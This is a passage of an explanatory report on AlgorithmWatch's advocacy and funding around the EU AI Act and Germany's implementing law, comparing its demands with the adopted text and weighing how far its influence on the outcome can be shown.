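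Angela Müller, then AlgorithmWatch's head of policy, wrote an expert statement, *Sachverständigenstellungnahme* (2022), for a Bundestag hearing on the AI Act in September 2022. She pointed out that researchers still had no systematic picture of which AI systems were in use, where and for what purpose. AlgorithmWatch had run into this problem when it compiled *Automating Society*. To address it, Müller proposed that the law require organisations using high-risk systems to enter them in the planned EU database.

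A year later, AlgorithmWatch published the first Bing Chat results as negotiations on the Act were entering their final phase. In *ChatGPT and Co*, Müller used them to argue for binding rules on generative AI instead of the voluntary code that Germany had proposed. The European Commission called the findings highly relevant to the DSA, and its later election guidelines cited AlgorithmWatch's research. AlgorithmWatch also drew on its experience of requesting data from Microsoft when it responded to a Commission consultation on researchers' access to platform data.

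The same people often do both research and policy work. The lobby register entry of July 2023 lists five employees who lobbied directly. Two of them, Müller and Clara Helming, are also listed as contributors to the Bing Chat study.

### Why Mercator's part is hard to isolate

Mercator's grant was already running when Müller spoke to the Bundestag, and may have paid for some of the preparation. But Müller's statement drew on two documents from before the grant, AlgorithmWatch's August 2021 submission to the European Commission and a November 2021 joint declaration by more than 120 organisations. Mercator therefore did not pay for developing these arguments, though it could have helped AlgorithmWatch to keep making them.

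Funders other than Mercator supported advocacy as well as research. In its description of the auditing project, AlgorithmWatch promised to use Landecker's support to influence the DSA and the AI Act in particular. The Schöpflin Stiftung says it wants to support AlgorithmWatch's awareness and advocacy work, and the Bosch and SustAIn projects included policy recommendations.

Even complete records of who paid whose salary would not show how much each foundation contributed to a policy result. In a hypothetical case, Landecker pays a researcher who finds a fault in a chatbot, Mercator pays a policy officer who drafts an amendment, and Schöpflin pays a press officer who gets the story into the newspapers. If parliament adopts the amendment and would not have done so without all three, each foundation can truthfully say that its money was necessary, but none can claim a particular percentage of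 the result. AlgorithmWatch's published accounts are much less detailed than such records, because they combine all grants into one sum.

Mercator may also have helped AlgorithmWatch indirectly. Schöpflin lists the European AI Fund, now the European AI & Society Fund, among AlgorithmWatch's other funders. The fund pools money from several foundations, and its annual report for 2023 names Carla Hustedt, the head of Mercator's digital programme, as co-chair. According to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, a Weizenbaum Institute policy paper, Mercator also funds the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a research project that monitors whether platforms give researchers the data the law requires. In 2025, AlgorithmWatch worked with the Collaboratory and the Mozilla Foundation on a request for daily lists of the most viral posts in each EU country, as it reports in *Happy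 Birthday, Digital Services Act!*. So AlgorithmWatch can benefit from research that Mercator funds elsewhere, and that money does not appear in AlgorithmWatch's accounts.

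## What did AlgorithmWatch want from the EU AI Act, and what did the law adopt?

The EU AI Act only partly meets most of AlgorithmWatch's main demands. It gives people a right to complain and, in some cases, a right to an explanation. Public authorities must register the high-risk AI systems they use, and some organisations must check how a system could affect people's rights before they use it. But lawmakers rejected a full ban on remote biometric identification in public, and they let police and migration authorities keep much of their AI use secret. AlgorithmWatch had called for action on all these points, alone or with other groups, before Stiftung Mercator's grant began.

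### From proposal to law

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then amend and adopt them. For the AI Act this took more than three years:

- **April 2021:** The Commission published its proposal.
- **August 2021:** AlgorithmWatch submitted its response.
- **November 2021:** AlgorithmWatch and more than a hundred other groups published joint demands.
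- **January 2022:** Mercator's grant began.
- **December 2022:** The Council settled its position.
- **June 2023:** The Parliament settled its position.
- **December 2023:** Negotiators agreed on a common text.
- **March 2024:** The Parliament approved the text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Artificial Intelligence Act in EU Slammed as Rights 'Failure'*.
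- **August 2024:** The Act entered into force.

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, placed strict duties on high-risk systems such as hiring software, and left most others unregulated. Nearly all the duties fell on providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, and few fell on deployers, the organisations that use it. AlgorithmWatch considered this a basic flaw, because a program that is harmless in one setting can do great damage in another.

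In its August 2021 response, summarised in AlgorithmWatch's *Draft AI Act*, AlgorithmWatch called for an impact assessment of every automated decision-making system, a list of all such systems in public authorities, affordable legal remedies, and a ban on biometric recognition in public spaces wherever it can lead to mass surveillance. On 30 November, 114 civil society organisations (2021) published a joint statement that made similar demands and also called for a right to an explanation and public reporting of AI's resource use and greenhouse gas emissions. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, AlgorithmWatch was one of ten groups that drafted the statement, which soon had more than 120 signatories.

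After the grant began, AlgorithmWatch mostly refined these positions. In 2022, it published detailed recommendations on the EU database and, based on its SustAIn project, on environmental reporting. It also responded to changes in the Council, where the Slovenian presidency had narrowed the definition of AI and governments wanted to exempt national security.

AlgorithmWatch's call for rules on general-purpose AI, the large models behind chatbots, came later still. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on these models, but the final Act has one. Of the demands AlgorithmWatch pressed during the grant, this is the one lawmakers most clearly adopted, though many others wanted the same.

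### The demands and the final text

The table compares the Commission's proposal with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Demand | Proposal, 2021 | Act, 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all remote biometric identification in public | Ban on live use by police, with exceptions | Similar ban with narrower exceptions (Article 5) | Mostly refused |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment for every high-risk use and every public-sector use | None | Duty for public bodies and some private deployers of high-risk systems (Article 27) | Met in part |
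| Public registration of systems in use | Only providers register | Public authorities also register high-risk uses, but police and migration entries are secret (Article 49) | Met in part |
| Right to complain and to a legal remedy | None | Right to complain to a supervisory authority (Article 85) | Met in part |
| Right to an explanation | None | Right limited to certain decisions based on high-risk systems (Article 86) | Met in part |
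| Public reporting of environmental cost | Voluntary codes only | Providers of general-purpose models document energy use (Article 53) | Met in part |

For example, if a bank uses a program to score loan applicants, the program's provider must register it in the EU database. Before using it, the bank must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, listing who is affected, what harm they could suffer and what the bank will do if harm occurs. A rejected applicant can ask what part the program played in the decision, and can complain if the bank seems to have broken the Act. But the bank doesn't have to register its use of the program, so a journalist can't look up which banks use it. A private employer that uses software to sort job applications usually doesn't have to carry out the assessment either.

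AlgorithmWatch cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal to support its demand for impact assessments. Dutch authorities had used an algorithm that treated dual nationality and low income as signs of risk, and had reclaimed money from people it flagged, without evidence of any crime. Tens of thousands of families fell into poverty, and more than a thousand children ended up in foster care. To assess the algorithm honestly beforehand, the authorities would have had to ask why it used nationality.

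It is less clear that Article 27 would have stopped the scheme. *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis by AlgorithmWatch and its partners, points out that deployers must list risks but have no explicit duty to judge whether these are acceptable or to prevent them where possible. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers also removed a requirement to consult outside groups and affected people. An authority could therefore describe a discriminatory system accurately, file the form and keep using the system, unless another law stopped it.

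The right to complain has a similar weakness. A supervisory authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not entitle complainants to a decision on their own case. AlgorithmWatch and its partners also objected that public interest groups could not lodge complaints. That objection seems too pessimistic, since Article 85 gives the right to "any natural or legal person", which would include an association. However, the Act does not expressly give such a group the right to represent an affected person, and people who don't know that software was used to assess them are unlikely to complain on their own.

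The environmental gain was small but started from almost nothing. AlgorithmWatch had asked for disclosure of the environmental impact of all AI systems, from training to the underlying infrastructure. The Act covers the energy use of general-purpose models, but not their use of water or minerals. Providers must give authorities the energy documentation on request but don't have to publish it. The Act also provides for technical standards on reporting and saving resources, which could help later.

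### Why lawmakers refused the rest

Access Now, another digital rights group, argues in *The EU AI Act* that the Parliament entered the final negotiations with a very strong text and then conceded much of it. This is broadly right about biometric identification. The Parliament had voted to ban all live identification in public spaces, and national governments restored the exceptions.

The exceptions reflect the governments' case against a complete ban. Police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find people suspected of certain serious crimes. If cameras could locate a kidnapped child within minutes, a complete ban could delay the rescue. But the system has to scan every passing face to find that child, and AlgorithmWatch and its partners consider this a violation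 of everyone's rights, whatever the purpose.

The conditions for live use are fairly strict on paper. A national law must first permit it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use. The rules for searching recordings are looser. According to a Bundestag paper, police need no official approval before or after a search to identify a suspect for the first time, and the Act does not clearly define where live identification ends and later identification begins. Police could therefore wait a while and search the recording under the looser rules.

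Governments also obtained an exemption for AI systems used solely for national security. They could point to the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. AlgorithmWatch and its partners replied that the European Court of Justice does not accept a blanket exemption and that each case needs its own justification.

Such broad secrecy for police and migration entries in the database is harder to defend. A suspect could exploit technical details of a surveillance system, which is a good reason to withhold them but a much weaker reason to hide from the public that an authority uses the system.

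Industry had more success with the definition of high risk. DOT Europe (2021), an association of internet companies, supported the Act's aims but asked for clearer, narrower definitions and an end to what it considered impractical rules on training data. The final Act lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk, even in a listed field such as hiring, if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. There is a sensible case for this exemption, since a program that converts CVs into a common format hardly needs the same controls as one that ranks applicants. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

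During the final negotiations, AlgorithmWatch and other groups warned that providers would use this choice to escape regulation, and asked lawmakers to restore the Commission's original classification. The request was awkward because in 2021 they had called the same fixed categories "dysfunctional", since the risk depends on where and how an organisation uses a system. The two positions are consistent only if the objection is to who decides. AlgorithmWatch wanted deployers to assess the context under public scrutiny, whereas the Act lets the company selling the product decide. The company must register its reasons, except for systems it supplies to police and migration authorities.

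### Taking the demands to Berlin

The Act leaves some choices to national lawmakers, so AlgorithmWatch took several demands it had lost in Brussels to the Bundestag. On 15 May 2024, the digital committee heard eight experts on how Germany should make these choices. The Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), shows their disagreement. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German start-up association wanted as few national rules as possible, because young companies sell across Europe and would struggle with different rules in each country. Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv wanted Germany to ban biometric identification in public spaces by private companies as well.

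Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, AlgorithmWatch's deputy head of policy, also argued for biometric bans. IEU Monitoring (2024) reports that the left-wing party Die Linke had suggested inviting AlgorithmWatch. A month later, the German banking association (Bankenverband, 2024) and other business groups sided with the start-ups and warned the Bundestag against adding stricter rules of its own.

In September 2025 the digital ministry presented a draft of the German implementing law. Sombetzki (2025), in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, gave AlgorithmWatch's response the following month:

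- **A national register:** Federal authorities should have to list all the automated decision-making systems they use, whatever their risk.
- **Independent supervision:** Data protection authorities should have a role in overseeing AI in policing, migration and the courts.
- **Easier complaints:** One office should remain the contact for a complaint from beginning to end.
- **An advisory board:** Civil society and researchers should have a formal place in supervision.

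With the register, AlgorithmWatch is still pursuing the 2021 demand that EU lawmakers refused. It argues that the EU database will cover only a few of the systems in use and say little about each. The register it designed with partners from research and public administration would also show what problem a system is meant to solve, how it affects people's rights, how much energy it uses and who is responsible for it. The Netherlands already has a national register. Germany's constitution prevents the federal government from imposing a single register on all levels of administration, so AlgorithmWatch proposes starting with federal authorities.

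The government wanted to create a new chamber for supervision inside the Bundesnetzagentur, the agency that regulates telecoms and energy. The agency's president and two vice-presidents would run it. AlgorithmWatch doubts their independence because the federal government makes the final decision on their appointment. It also doubts their expertise because one vice-president deals only with energy. The AI Act allows an authority other than the data protection offices if it is equally independent, so the strongest part of AlgorithmWatch's objection is its question about how the law would guarantee this independence.

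The government had changed the bill by the time AlgorithmWatch testified again in March 2026. In an updated statement, Sombetzki (2026) welcomed few of the changes. The bill now included a general duty to involve civil society, but no advisory board. The government had dropped a promise that the complaints system would be easily accessible and user-friendly, and had cut the planned supervision posts from 99.7 in an August 2025 version to 33.2. The bill still included no national register.

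The Bundestag passed the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) on 11 June 2026. In *KI-MIG* (2026), TÜV-Verband, the association of technical inspection companies, welcomed the concentration of supervision in one agency. On 29 July, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it was taking up its central role immediately. The EU deadline for setting up national supervision had passed almost a year earlier, and the Act's bans had applied since February 2025 without a working authority in Germany to take complaints about them.

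AlgorithmWatch probably got neither the register nor a national biometric ban. It still listed both as aims when it updated its entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register on 1 July, three weeks after the vote.

Meanwhile, the federal government moved in the opposite direction on biometrics. In March 2026 the interior and justice ministries published drafts that would let police compare faces automatically with pictures on the internet. AlgorithmWatch (2026) replied that the purposes named in the drafts did not justify the dangers. An expert opinion it had commissioned, published in September 2025, found that such a search is not technically practicable without first building a database. The AI Act bans AI systems that build face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet, so if the expert is right, police would find the new power very hard to use lawfully.

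### The EU postpones its own rules

Several of the provisions AlgorithmWatch campaigned for have yet to take effect. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the new timetable, set out in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI built into regulated products follow in August 2028. The impact assessment is one of the postponed duties, so banks and public authorities do not have to carry one out yet. The right to an explanation also depends on the high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

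Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies can follow such standards to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. In 2021, AlgorithmWatch had asked for civil society to take part in this work, because standards that seem technical can settle questions about rights. The delay gives AlgorithmWatch more time to take part, but opponents can also use that time to weaken the rules.

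The amendments also simplify duties for smaller organisations and ban AI for making child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual deepfakes, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the reform from the opposite position to AlgorithmWatch's, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has gained time without solving this problem. Further changes before December 2027 are therefore quite possible.

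### Did AlgorithmWatch cause any of the changes?

In their 2024 analysis, AlgorithmWatch and its partners claim two outright successes for their coalition. They write that they "successfully convinced" the EU institutions of the need for fundamental rights impact assessments and persuaded decision-makers to extend transparency duties to deployers. Eleven people from nine organisations contributed to the analysis, including two from AlgorithmWatch. They thank Sarah Chander of the Equinox Racial Justice Institute for leading the group for three years.

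The claims are plausible for the coalition as a whole, because neither rule was in the Commission's proposal and the groups had asked for both in November 2021. AlgorithmWatch's part is much harder to separate out. EDRi (2021), a European network of digital rights groups, and Access Now (2021) responded to the Commission in the same month as AlgorithmWatch. Access Now also criticised the lack of duties on deployers and asked for a broader database. The Council's position of December 2022 already required certain public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems, so governments had accepted part of this demand a year before the final deal.

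Showing that AlgorithmWatch changed the AI Act would require evidence that the text would have been different without it. That evidence could be an amendment that a member of Parliament tabled in AlgorithmWatch's wording soon after a recorded meeting with its staff. It could also be a negotiator's account of where a clause came from, which would be more convincing from an official or a political opponent than from an ally. In either case, one would still have to check whether another group had proposed the same text first.

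AlgorithmWatch's influence would be easiest to trace through a demand that only it made. Its call to register every public-sector system regardless of risk went further than the joint statement, but lawmakers rejected it and adopted a version closer to what the whole coalition wanted. In Germany, the bill gained a duty to involve civil society after AlgorithmWatch complained that it lacked one, but vzbv had asked for an advisory board as early as May 2024.

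The German register could one day provide a better test. AlgorithmWatch has published a detailed design for it, which specifies the contents of each entry and a connection to the EU database. If the government built a register with the same unusual features, it would be fairly easy to see that the government had borrowed from AlgorithmWatch.

AlgorithmWatch may also have helped prevent weaker rules, which the text of the law would not show. Without the campaign, the exceptions for police might have been wider, or negotiators might have dropped the duty to register in the final talks. Drafts and notes from the negotiations could show this if they recorded a weaker proposal and why negotiators rejected it.
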